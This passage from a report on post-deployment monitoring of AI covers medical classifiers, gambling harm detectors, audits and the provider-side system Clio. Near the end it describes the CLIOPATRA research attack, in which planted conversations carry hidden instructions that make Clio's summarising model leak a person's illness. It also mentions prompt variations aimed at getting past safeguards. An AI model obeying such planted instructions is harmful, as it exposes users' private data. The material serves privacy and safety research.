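The researchers also changed the mix of patients to test how large a change the detector needed before it could detect it. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 and over. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. In another experiment, they raised the proportion of men, and the change became statistically significant at a 40% increase with 4,000 images but never did with 500. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

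Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) examined what an alarm means in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and rotation, and gave them to two public classifiers. One monitor tracked a summary of the classifiers' internal representation of each image and raised an alarm in 97% of cases. Another tracked the classifiers' outputs and raised an alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms about 3% to 7% of the time.

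The researchers then used the mathematics of the classifiers' last layer to construct six changes that altered the internal representation without altering any output. The first monitor raised an alarm for all six, although none could have affected a diagnosis, while the output monitor raised no alarms.

Monitoring outputs alone isn't enough either. Output signals best predicted how much worse the classifiers' probabilities became, but the monitor of internal representations best predicted loss of AUC. Some of the altered images made the probabilities better calibrated. When the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs of two other classifiers, the output monitor detected all of the larger shifts and the representation monitor detected none of them. The original two classifiers were fairly weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the other two reached 0.77, and tests on them also showed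 that an alarm can occur without harm.

A drift alarm is a reason to investigate. An operator would see its detector's inputs change during every World Cup, when people who rarely bet open accounts, but the detector might still handle them well. In 2023, Shen and colleagues listed telling relevant shifts from irrelevant ones among the unsolved problems of monitoring. They also warned that tracking many measures produces too many alarms. Each extra measure adds another chance of a misleading result, as each extra use does when a model is tested for 20 uses at once.

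### Changes in outputs

The simplest output to watch is the share of customers the detector flags. In the invented table near the start of this report, the detector flagged 135 of 1,000 customers, or 13.5%. An overnight jump to 25% would be a reason to investigate.

The total number of customers flagged can stay the same while the detector gets worse. The detector originally flagged 40 of the 50 customers who were coming to harm, plus 95 others. Suppose it deteriorates until it flags only 25 of the 50 but wrongly flags 110 others. The total is still 135, although sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. A rising total could mean either that the detector has got worse or that more customers are in trouble.

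Averages can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of hospital sites in their data, the classifier's average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. An operator could likewise track its flags separately for sports bettors and slots players, but it would have more measures to follow and more false alarms.

### User overrides

Disagreement between staff and a system is an early sign that something is wrong. At the Mayo Clinic, radiologists who review the results of four of the algorithms can click to accept each result, send it for correction or reject it. A rise in rejections would deserve attention, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that an algorithm had deteriorated, because radiologists often reject a result when the scan is too noisy to measure.

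Acceptances are also hard to interpret. Cook and colleagues point out that radiologists can look at a result and use it without clicking anything. They also traced a sudden peak in clicks on one algorithm's results to a new user who was interested in a different algorithm and had clicked on the wrong results. Staff who trust a system too much may accept its mistakes, so a low override rate could mean that the system is good or that staff aren't checking its results.

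This signal disappears when the system works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses letting AI report normal X-rays in Britain without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by auditing disagreements between readers, which is impossible without a second reader. The article suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. If they found no missed abnormalities, the rule of three would give an upper limit on how often the AI wrongly calls an X-ray normal.

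An operator could do the same with customers its detector hasn't flagged. If its staff reviewed only flagged accounts, they could correct false alarms but would never see the customers the detector missed.

### How many confirmed cases a test needs

To find out whether sensitivity has fallen, the operator has to know which customers came to harm. Suppose the detector had a sensitivity of 85% when the vendor validated it, and the operator wants to know if it has dropped to 75%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of harmed customers it needs is approximately

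n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. Putting in 0.85 and 0.75 gives about 91.

If 2% of customers come to harm, the operator has to follow about 4,550 customers to find 91 who were harmed. Detecting a smaller fall in performance requires following far more customers.

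| Fall in sensitivity | Harmed customers needed | Customers to follow at 2% prevalence | Customers to follow at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 4,550 | 910 |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | 17,100 | 3,420 |

The calculation treats the original 85% as exact. If that figure also came from a sample, the operator would need about 197 harmed customers in each sample to detect a fall to 75%.

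Outcomes also take time to collect. If the operator surveys 1,000 customers a month, three months after the detector scored them, it would need about four and a half months to reach 4,550 customers. With the three-month wait, it would have a result after about seven and a half months. A fall to 80% would take about 20 months to detect, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the model.

The operator has to survey both flagged and unflagged customers. If it surveyed only flagged customers, it could calculate how many flags were right, but not how many customers the detector missed. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients who test negative often don't get the definitive examination that would show whether the test was wrong. The operator can save money by surveying most flagged customers and a random sample of unflagged ones, then weighting the answers to represent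 all customers.

Checking AI performance also takes a lot of work in medicine. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a 2025 study of a detector for bleeding in the brain, describes the usual check on radiology AI as a retrospective comparison with labels that radiologists laboriously produce by hand. Many hospitals do less. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, they frequently rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of adverse events.

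Running a separate 5% test each month and stopping at the first bad result would shorten the wait, but it would give an operator a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. Statisticians avoid this with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that dates from 1954.

For the harm detector, the operator would keep a running total, adding 0.85 whenever the detector missed a harmed customer and subtracting 0.15 whenever it found one. If sensitivity is still 85%, these changes cancel out on average. If it has fallen to 75%, the total rises by an average of 0.10 per harmed customer. The operator doesn't let the total drop below zero, so earlier good results can't offset a later decline. An alarm goes off when the total crosses a limit, which the operator sets high enough to keep false alarms rare over the whole monitoring period.

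### When a successful warning looks false

All of these calculations assume that the detector doesn't affect the outcome. But the operator bought it to prevent harm, and whenever a warning works, the customer is recorded as flagged but unharmed.

Suppose a detector flags 40 of 50 customers who are heading for harm. Staff call those 40 and prevent harm to half of them. By the end of the year, 20 flagged customers and 10 unflagged ones have come to harm. The detector identified 80% of the people at risk, but its apparent sensitivity, calculated only from those who came to harm, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If better training enabled staff to protect 36 of the 40, apparent sensitivity would drop to 4 out of 14, or 29%. If staff stopped calling anyone, it would return to 80%. An operator that watched only this number might conclude that the detector was failing just when the programme was preventing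 the most harm.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking predictions only against patients who received no extra treatment, because treatment can change the outcome. This introduces a different bias, since untreated patients are mostly low-risk. The researchers account for this by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. If the model is accurate, about 20% of the untreated patients it gave a 20% risk of a complication should have had one, even if few high-risk patients remain in the data.

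The method works if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Treating a patient because they look frail would violate this, unless the records include frailty and the monitor accounts for it. The second assumption allows doctors to act on unrecorded information, provided the resulting bias stays the same over time. The monitor then gets the level of risk wrong but can still detect a change in it. Neither assumption is easy to verify from the data.

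Doctors' trust in a model can delay the detection of its errors. In one set of simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. When the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the problem, because hardly any of those patients were left untreated. When the model also went wrong for low-risk patients, the doctors' trust made little difference.

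The researchers also tried the method on past records of nausea and vomiting after surgery, from a registry of 2,434 patients. They trained a model on patients from before June 2019, stopped updating it, and ran the monitor from mid-December 2019 as if it were live, allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. Possible causes included new rules on anti-sickness drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health. The monitor couldn't identify the cause, so a hospital would still have had to investigate.

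*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of choosing both the data and what to measure. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors use the model to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. The paper compares ordinary care, in which doctors choose freely, with a system that assigns appointments partly at random.

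| What the hospital monitors | If it assigns follow-up partly at random | If doctors choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| How often predictions are right, on average | Every patient must have some chance of each option | The same, plus no unrecorded reason for the choice that also affects the outcome. The hospital must first study how doctors choose |
| How often predictions are right in chosen subgroups | The same as for the average | The same as for the average |
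| Whether predictions are too extreme for any group | No further assumption | No unrecorded reason for the choice that also affects the outcome |

Random assignment solves the problem because the hospital knows each patient's chance of getting an appointment and can give more weight to the kinds of patient who rarely get one. Every patient must have some chance of each option. Without random assignment, this requirement becomes harder to meet as the model improves, because doctors follow a good model more closely.

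In simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of the appointments was the fastest to raise an alarm in some situations and among the slowest in others. Of the methods that corrected for the appointments, checking for predictions that were too extreme was consistently the most likely to detect a problem. Random assignment helped only when the model had gone wrong for patients who received follow-up, because doctors seldom chose follow-up on their own. For this case, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to check for overly extreme predictions in data from ordinary care. But an alarm from this check can be hard to interpret, because the model may have been wrong about a small group from the start.

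A gambling operator could also use random assignment, by not calling a few of the customers it flags. That would be hard to justify for the customers at greatest risk. The operator could randomise only customers whose scores are close to the cut-off, where the need for a call is least clear, but it would then learn little about the detector's highest scores. Sending different kinds of warning at random would be easier to defend and would show which works best, but not what happens to people who get no warning.

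*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another kind of method, intended to identify whether a shift in the data was caused by the model's own predictions or by something outside the model. This would be useful when predictions make themselves come true. For instance, Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model has labelled high-risk, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

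### A gambling detector after 30 months

The Quebec detector described earlier is one of the few gambling models that researchers have retested. In *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, Murch, Kairouz and French (2023) returned to the same provincial gambling site in 2022. They asked 11,258 customers to complete the Problem Gambling Severity Index and compared the answers with the predictions of two models from the 2019 study. The models used ten facts about each customer's deposits, bets and account.

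Both the inputs and the customers' reported problems had drifted, and the models' sensitivity and specificity had changed significantly at the original cut-offs. The researchers restored the earlier performance by choosing new cut-offs. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System*, the team's conference abstract, gives figures for identifying people who scored 8 or more, the range for problem gambling.

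| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the study | 9,145 | 11,258 |
| Sensitivity | 81.94% | 81.88% |
| Specificity | 72.20% | 73.94% |

The 2022 figures are so close to the originals that they probably reflect the new cut-offs. If so, the model could still rank customers usefully, but an operator that kept the old cut-off would have had a detector that performed differently from the one it validated.

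Murch and colleagues conclude that such models may continue to work adequately 30 months after validation, while the review *Online Gambling Detection Systems* cites the same research as evidence that gambling models can decay quickly. Both descriptions fit a model that needed a new cut-off. The operator couldn't have chosen that cut-off from drift alarms alone, because it needed thousands of fresh questionnaire answers. Two surveys also can't show when the change happened, and the pandemic fell between them.

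It also helps to know how large a fall in performance would matter to the people affected. In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 imaginary detectors and asked whether each was good enough to use. Their answers implied minimum standards of about 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity. The Quebec detector meets both. The hypothetical detector whose sensitivity fell from 85% to 75% would only just remain acceptable.

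The charts didn't show how common gambling problems are, and participants might have set stricter standards if they had known. If 2% of customers had a gambling problem, a detector that only just met the participants' standards would be wrong about roughly 95 of every 100 customers it flagged.

### What incident reports contain

When other monitoring fails, someone may still report that a system hurt a patient. The FDA keeps a public database of reports about medical devices, each coded as a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports on AI-enabled devices. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised 1,247 such devices, and the database held 1,852 reports about them, or about one and a half per device.

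The researchers used GPT-4.1 to assign event codes independently to the 1,841 reports with usable text. Its codes differed from the manufacturer's in 119 cases. Four people reviewed the six differences that involved a death. They all agreed that one report coded as an injury described a death, and that three coded as deaths should have been coded as malfunctions.

The report of the miscoded death also shows that an incident may have little to do with AI. A stroke patient who couldn't understand what staff were saying vomited during an MRI scan and died. According to the report, staff didn't see her distress because of the head coil and the position of a camera. Similarly, manufacturers often used the code "poor quality image" for one ultrasound system whose probe had a faulty component. When GPT-4.1 coded all the reports, faulty components were the second most common problem. The total number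 of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many errors AI made.

The database is even less informative about errors that nobody recognises. If an AI tool misclassifies a tumour as normal, the doctor may find it a year later without connecting the delay to the software. The article on autonomous X-ray reporting also warns that people report only a small share of problems with medical devices. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone, because that requires knowing how often people used each device. A device with no reports might be safe or might rarely be used.

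Incident reports are still valuable for rare, severe failures. An operator that followed 4,550 customers might not find any case of its chatbot encouraging someone in crisis to keep gambling, but one detailed complaint would be enough to start an investigation.

### Monitoring free-text answers

A chatbot's answers are harder to monitor than a risk score because there's often no single outcome to compare them with. An answer can be correct but unclear, or helpful apart from one dangerous sentence. The operator can ask experts to read a random sample of conversations, plus others that look risky. Because experts are expensive, many developers use another language model to grade answers automatically.

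Graders also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two models judge the 119 disputed event codes, choosing between GPT-4.1's code and the manufacturer's. One judge was GPT-4.1 itself, and the researchers added Claude Sonnet 4.5 because a model may favour its own work. GPT-4.1 chose its own code in 102 cases, while Claude chose GPT-4.1's in 80. Human reviewers, who saw a smaller sample, chose GPT-4.1's event codes 88% of the time, so GPT-4.1's preference for its own codes may have been largely justified.

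A change in the grader can look just like a change in the chatbot. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader rejects 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. The grader's overall rejection rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

If the share of bad answers doubles to 4%, the rejection rate rises to 8.4%. But if the chatbot stays the same and an update leads the grader to reject 7% of good answers, the rate rises to 8.7%. The operator couldn't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the chatbot was giving bad answers twice as often or the grader had become slightly stricter.

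*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already marked. If its scores on those cases change, the grader has changed. But a grader can score old cases consistently and still misjudge new kinds of question, so clinicians also need to review new cases. When the grader blocks bad answers before anyone sees them, clinicians should review both the answers it blocks and those it lets through.

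An expert may have to read many accepted answers to find one that the grader should have rejected. In 10,000 answers with the original error rates, the grader would reject 670, of which 180 were bad, and accept 9,330, of which 20 were bad. An expert who read 200 of the accepted answers at random would have about a 65% chance of finding no bad ones. An expert who read 200 rejected answers would find about 54 bad ones, but the grader had already caught those. Adding conversations on dangerous subjects to the random sample therefore makes sense, as long as the operator doesn't treat their error rate as typical.

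Because the same question can produce different answers, Armoundas and Singh also recommend sampling outputs repeatedly and monitoring a product more closely if the answers vary a lot. They suggest that a system should alert users when a case is unlike any it has processed before, which would give developers a list of gaps to work on. They would also like a central registry of errors made by generative AI, with new definitions of error, since the existing categories of device failure don't fit a misleading paragraph well.

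### Official guidance and who does the monitoring

Official guidance increasingly treats approval as one stage in a product's life. The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans, issued in December 2024, lets a manufacturer describe updates to its model in advance and then make them without a new application. In 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled device software throughout its life. The principles that the FDA and Health Canada issued in 2021 already included monitoring models in real use. Outside medicine, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to monitor the outcomes of automated systems on a schedule and to guard against unintended results.

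*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and argues for statistical tests that need few labelled cases. Such tests would reduce the cost of monitoring, but an operator would still need confirmed outcomes for some customers to measure its detector's sensitivity.

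No single organisation has all the information needed to monitor performance. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and the stability of the system, while the organisations that use it watch for effects on safety and on people's work. It compares this to the continuing checks hospitals make on their doctors and imaging equipment. Ideally, monitoring would also cover patients' health, but separate organisations hold the relevant records and can't always share them. A gambling operator has the same difficulty, because it can't tell whether a customer who stops betting on its site has recovered or moved to a competitor.

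Feng and colleagues recommend that whoever runs a monitoring system document its expected performance. The hypothetical operator would state that its survey has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, and that the survey would take about seven and a half months. A regulator could then decide whether that was soon enough.

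## What monitoring can detect about a change of use

An operator's marketing department could start sending bonus offers to the customers its harm detector flags without changing any of the signals the operator uses to monitor the detector's performance. The detector would still run on schedule, read the same account data and flag the same people.

Over time, the new use could even make the detector look better. In the earlier promotion example, it flagged 400 of the 500 customers whom gambling was harming and 950 of the other 9,500. If the offers then led 95 of those 950 into harmful gambling, the detector would have flagged 495 of 595 harmed customers. Its apparent sensitivity would rise from 80% to 83%, and the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to 37%.

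Automatic alarms don't solve this problem. Shen and colleagues point out that every anomaly detection method needs someone to specify what counts as an anomaly, and that an adversary who knows the measures may be able to game them. Audits can also miss a change of use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that unintended uses can emerge after release, but that an audit may cover only whether a model complies when people use it within reason. An auditor with those instructions could pass the detector without asking who else receives its scores.

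### Which records could reveal a new use

Someone has to look at records of use to notice a change of aim. A reversed objective appears in a system's settings and run logs, retraining appears in the training records, and a new instruction appears in the prompt history, if anyone keeps it. If staff use the same score for a new decision, the evidence is in access logs, data lineage and how the operator treats its customers.

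An access log records who opened the scores and when, but it can't show whether a marketing system used them to leave out flagged customers or to target them. British operators must keep marketing away from customers who show strong indicators of harm, so their marketing systems have to read the flags, and an entry from marketing is not suspicious in itself.

Data lineage is more informative because it records where each piece of data came from and which later tables, models and campaigns used it. An auditor could follow the flag into a campaign's selection rule and see whether the rule keeps flagged customers or drops them, a difference that may be only one word of code. The auditor can't trace the flag this way if someone downloads the scores and uploads a mailing list by hand.

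Retraining a model through its developer's service also leaves evidence. OpenAI, for example, keeps records of fine-tuning jobs until they are deleted, even for customers whose ordinary prompts it doesn't store.

None of these records would help if the marketing department had trained a separate model on revenue, as DraftKings reportedly did, because that model would not need to use the risk score. An investigator would instead have to look at which customers received promotions.

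### Who can see what

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what happens to people as a result. Different organisations hold each kind.

| | Prompts and outputs | Decisions based on them | Effects on people |
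|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Often, depending on the contract | No | Only through reports |
| Developer of a model the deployer runs itself | No | No | Only through reports |
| Deployer | Yes, if it keeps them | Yes | Partly |
| Regulator | What it can demand | What it can demand | Complaints, surveys |
| Affected person | Only their own messages | Only their own treatment | Their own |

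If an operator asks a hosted model to rate a customer's risk from 0 to 100, the developer receives the same request whether the number goes to a trained adviser or to the marketing department. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that even companies that control access to their models have a limited view of how customers use them.

Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't observe how people use it, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. If the deployer rents servers, some visibility remains because the host still processes the usage data, as Stein and colleagues point out. If the deployer runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the organisation sees that data.

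Researchers are working on ways to trace models that have left their developer's control. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers can train a model to output its name and version or embed a watermark in its weights. With other methods, researchers try to infer whether someone made one model by fine-tuning another. An investigator who had found a suspicious marketing model might use such methods to show that it came from a harm detector. Finding the marketing model, and learning what the operator did with its scores, would require other evidence.

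The deployer has the most complete view of how the model is used, but it may also have changed that use itself. Its departments may not share what they know with each other. A harm team that can't see campaign records can't tell that marketing is contacting the people the team is trying to protect.

A regulator can overcome this by demanding records, provided it has the power and knows what to ask for. *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), a study paid for by the Massachusetts gambling regulator, found that the industry uses AI both to optimise offers and to detect risk. The study reviewed 68 papers on behavioural signs of harm but left out many commercial detectors because too little was known about their methods. Interviewees also described regulators' limited technical capacity as an obstacle.

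Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could ask companies what their AI requests are for, by category, such as screening job applicants or providing therapy. A gambling regulator could likewise ask how many requests concern harm and how many concern promotions. Companies might object that the answers would reveal their plans to competitors.

The law may also give a regulator little reason to ask about a change of use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that EU law leaves a gap around the reuse of trained models. For example, patients might agree to let researchers use their data, and an insurer might later use the resulting model to score applicants.

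### How developers monitor hosted models

Developers that host their own models can look for new uses in the prompts they receive. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. One language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can then browse the groups without deciding beforehand what to look for. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

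In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. It has also found real abuse, including accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In another case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

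Clio would be less likely to notice one gambling operator changing its instructions. The published analyses exclude business customers and discard any group of conversations that comes from only a few accounts. Anthropic's safety investigations don't discard these small groups and do include some business traffic, but they leave out certain customers, including trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish a user's intent, show what happens after a conversation or prove that a behaviour is absent.

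How much a provider can analyse depends on its privacy terms. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have this content excluded, but then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversations from its developer service by default, except for its most capable models. If its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years.

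Anthropic introduced the exception in June 2026. For these models it keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even for most customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

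Many businesses found the requirement hard to accept, and both companies have since announced alternatives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related conversations. The conversations remain in storage the customer controls or are encrypted with keys the customer holds, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

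Alerting the operator makes sense for the dangers Anthropic has in mind, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords. A bank, for example, would want to know if a thief was using its Anthropic account. But these checks aren't designed to detect an operator turning its own harm detector into a marketing tool. Even if they did detect this, the alert would go to the operator responsible.

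### An audit of who receives promotions

An auditor with access to the operator's records can test for the new use directly by comparing how the operator treats customers with high and low risk scores. In a hypothetical audit, the auditor selects 400 high-risk and 400 low-risk customers who had spent equal amounts before the campaign. The auditor finds that the operator sent promotions to 200 of the high-risk customers (50%) and 140 of the low-risk customers (35%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

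Chance alone would produce some gap. If risk made no difference, the best estimate of the promotion rate in both groups would be 340 out of 800, or 42.5%, and the standard error of the gap would be

√[0.425 × 0.575 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.035

The observed gap of 15 percentage points is about 4.3 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in fewer than one in 50,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 22 percentage points.

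Matching on spending matters because operators have an ordinary commercial reason to reward big spenders, and people with gambling problems often spend a lot. The table shows an operator that ignores risk and sends promotions to 60% of high spenders and 20% of low spenders.

| | High spenders | Low spenders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers who received a promotion | 180 of 300 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
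| Low-risk customers who received a promotion | 90 of 150 (60%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

The totals are the same as in the matched audit, although nobody used a risk score. An auditor who looked only at the last column could accuse this operator of targeting risk when it was rewarding spending.

The unmatched gap is still worth reporting because high-risk customers are receiving more promotions, and a person in debt is no better off for having been chosen for their spending. The matched comparison tests only whether something connected with risk, other than past spending, affects who gets an offer. The auditor also has to measure spending before the promotions began, because successful promotions raise their recipients' spending, and matching on the higher figure could hide part of the gap.

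A matched gap of 15 points could arise without anyone using the detector. A revenue model might predict that customers who play late at night respond well to offers, and those customers might also have high risk scores. Marketing staff might be writing to everyone who has stopped betting for a week, including people who are trying to quit. Or high-risk customers might ask for bonuses more often.

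If the detector flags everyone who scores 70 or more, customers who score 69 and 70 should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden jump in promotions at 70 would be good evidence that someone used the flag. With access to the campaign software, the auditor could also shuffle the risk scores and run the selection again. If the list of recipients changed, the software must be using the scores.

Even that wouldn't establish intent. An engineer might have given a revenue model every available column of customer data without noticing that one was the risk score. Emails and meeting minutes are better evidence of intent. Sometimes intent doesn't matter, though. If the high-risk customers in this audit showed strong indicators of harm, a British operator should not have marketed to any of them, so a rate of 50% would be a failure whatever the reason.

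An audit with 400 customers in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 percentage points, but it can miss smaller ones. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 35%, it would need about 1,470 customers in each group.

### Audits, test accounts, complaints and whistleblowers

When an operator won't open its records, outsiders have to rely on other sources of evidence.

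| Method | What it catches best | How late | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit from inside | Patterns across all customers, and the software behind them | Weeks or months after someone orders it | Staff time and access to confidential records |
| Test accounts | The operator's response to a particular kind of behaviour | Weeks | Money lost on bets |
| Complaints and lawsuits | Treatment that a customer notices and objects to | Months to many years | Legal fees, after the harm has occurred |
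| Whistleblowers | Intentions, ignored warnings and abandoned plans | Often years | Risk to the person's career |

An inside audit is the only one of these that can produce the promotion table, because only the operator holds risk scores and marketing records for the same customers. But the audit isn't independent, because the operator chooses the question and the definition of high risk, and decides whether to publish the answer.

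Test accounts don't require the operator's cooperation. ProPublica's reporter lost $10,000 over ten weeks to get a clear result about one account. Showing a pattern across accounts would take many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between promotion rates of 50% and 35%, testers would need about 167 accounts that imitated problem gambling and another 167 that spent as much without doing so. If each lost $10,000, the test would cost more than $3 million. Opening hundreds of accounts would also be difficult because operators check their customers' identities. The testers could also develop gambling problems themselves.

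Complaints require little work from regulators, but a customer sees only their own offers and may never learn that a score exists. Complaints can also take years to resolve. An anonymous customer with a gambling addiction sued Sky Betting and Gaming over personalised marketing it sent him between 2017 and 2019. In January 2025, the High Court in London ruled that the company had profiled him for marketing without sufficient consent (Insurance Journal, 2025).

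The main question on appeal from that ruling was what a company must prove to show that someone gave consent, according to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court found the judge's approach to this question legally wrong, and that the case is going back to the High Court. The courts had still not settled whether the messages were lawful nearly seven years after the last one was sent.

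Whistleblowers can reveal internal warnings and decisions that other methods miss. DraftKings employees reportedly warned about problem gamblers and were told not to add protections, which no test account could have revealed. But whistleblowers' accounts can come late. The company allegedly began building its promotion model in mid-2023, and the public didn't hear about it until September 2026. Former employees may also know only part of the story or resent the company, so investigators need documents to check what they say.

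The slower methods can still lead to a faster one. Five days after the Times published the former employees' accounts, Massachusetts regulators announced their review of operators' AI. Unlike the newspaper, the regulators can ask for the data behind the promotions.

### The objection that monitoring is intrusive

Detecting new uses of a chatbot requires examining what people say to it, which may include details of their illnesses, debts and arguments at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users. A company could also repurpose the monitoring data, for example by identifying gamblers from records it collected to check that nobody was exploiting them.

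Anthropic replies that analysts can study groups of conversations without reading individual ones. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final descriptions of groups. But for safety investigations, Anthropic removes some of these protections to trace abuse to particular accounts, and it limits access to a small number of staff.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that even the grouped descriptions can leak private information. The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker plants many fake conversations with the same details, so that the system groups them with the person's real conversation and the group is large enough to keep. The fake conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the person's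 illness in its description.

The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. The researchers used artificial medical conversations and their own copy of Clio, so they exposed no real patients. When they analysed more conversations at once, the attack worked on fewer people but remained accurate.

Anthropic has since let outside researchers run studies with Clio, and reported that an independent privacy audit failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an outsider who both plants conversations and reads the published results. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, potentially millions, and would prefer a system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

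Much of the monitoring that would reveal a change of use doesn't involve conversations. Access logs and campaign rules mostly describe what staff and software do. The promotion audit needs sensitive data, but the operator already holds it. An auditor working on the operator's premises could give the regulator just four numbers: 200 of 400 and 140 of 400. The auditor would have to withhold results for very small groups, because a count might identify someone.

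Keeping the data with the deployer protects privacy but makes the monitoring less independent, since the deployer may be the one who changed the use. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring the deployer to keep its logs for a fixed period and by appointing an auditor to inspect them.

Counts are not enough to detect a new use that consists of what a chatbot says, such as encouraging customers to keep betting, so someone has to read conversations. An independent auditor could read a random sample with the names removed, which would intrude on far fewer people than permanently monitoring everyone. The sample would have to be fairly large to show that such conversations are rare, by the rule of three.

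## Ways to keep a model within the use that was tested

Monitoring detects a change of use only after it has happened. Vendors, operators and lawmakers can also try to prevent the change, but none of their measures blocks all four routes to a new aim in every case.

| Measure | Routes it can block | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs, outputs and instructions | New instruction | Use the same score for another decision |
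| Locked model and settings | Reversed objective, retraining | Build a separate model |
| Approval for each use | Any route, if the seller makes the change | The customer makes the change instead |
| Keeping risk scores away from marketing | New decision | Select customers by expected revenue |
| Legal limits on purpose | New decision, and retraining under one proposal | Obtain broad consent, or escape notice |
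| Bans on exploiting people | Any route that leads to serious harm | Dispute the harm or its cause |

### Narrowing the product

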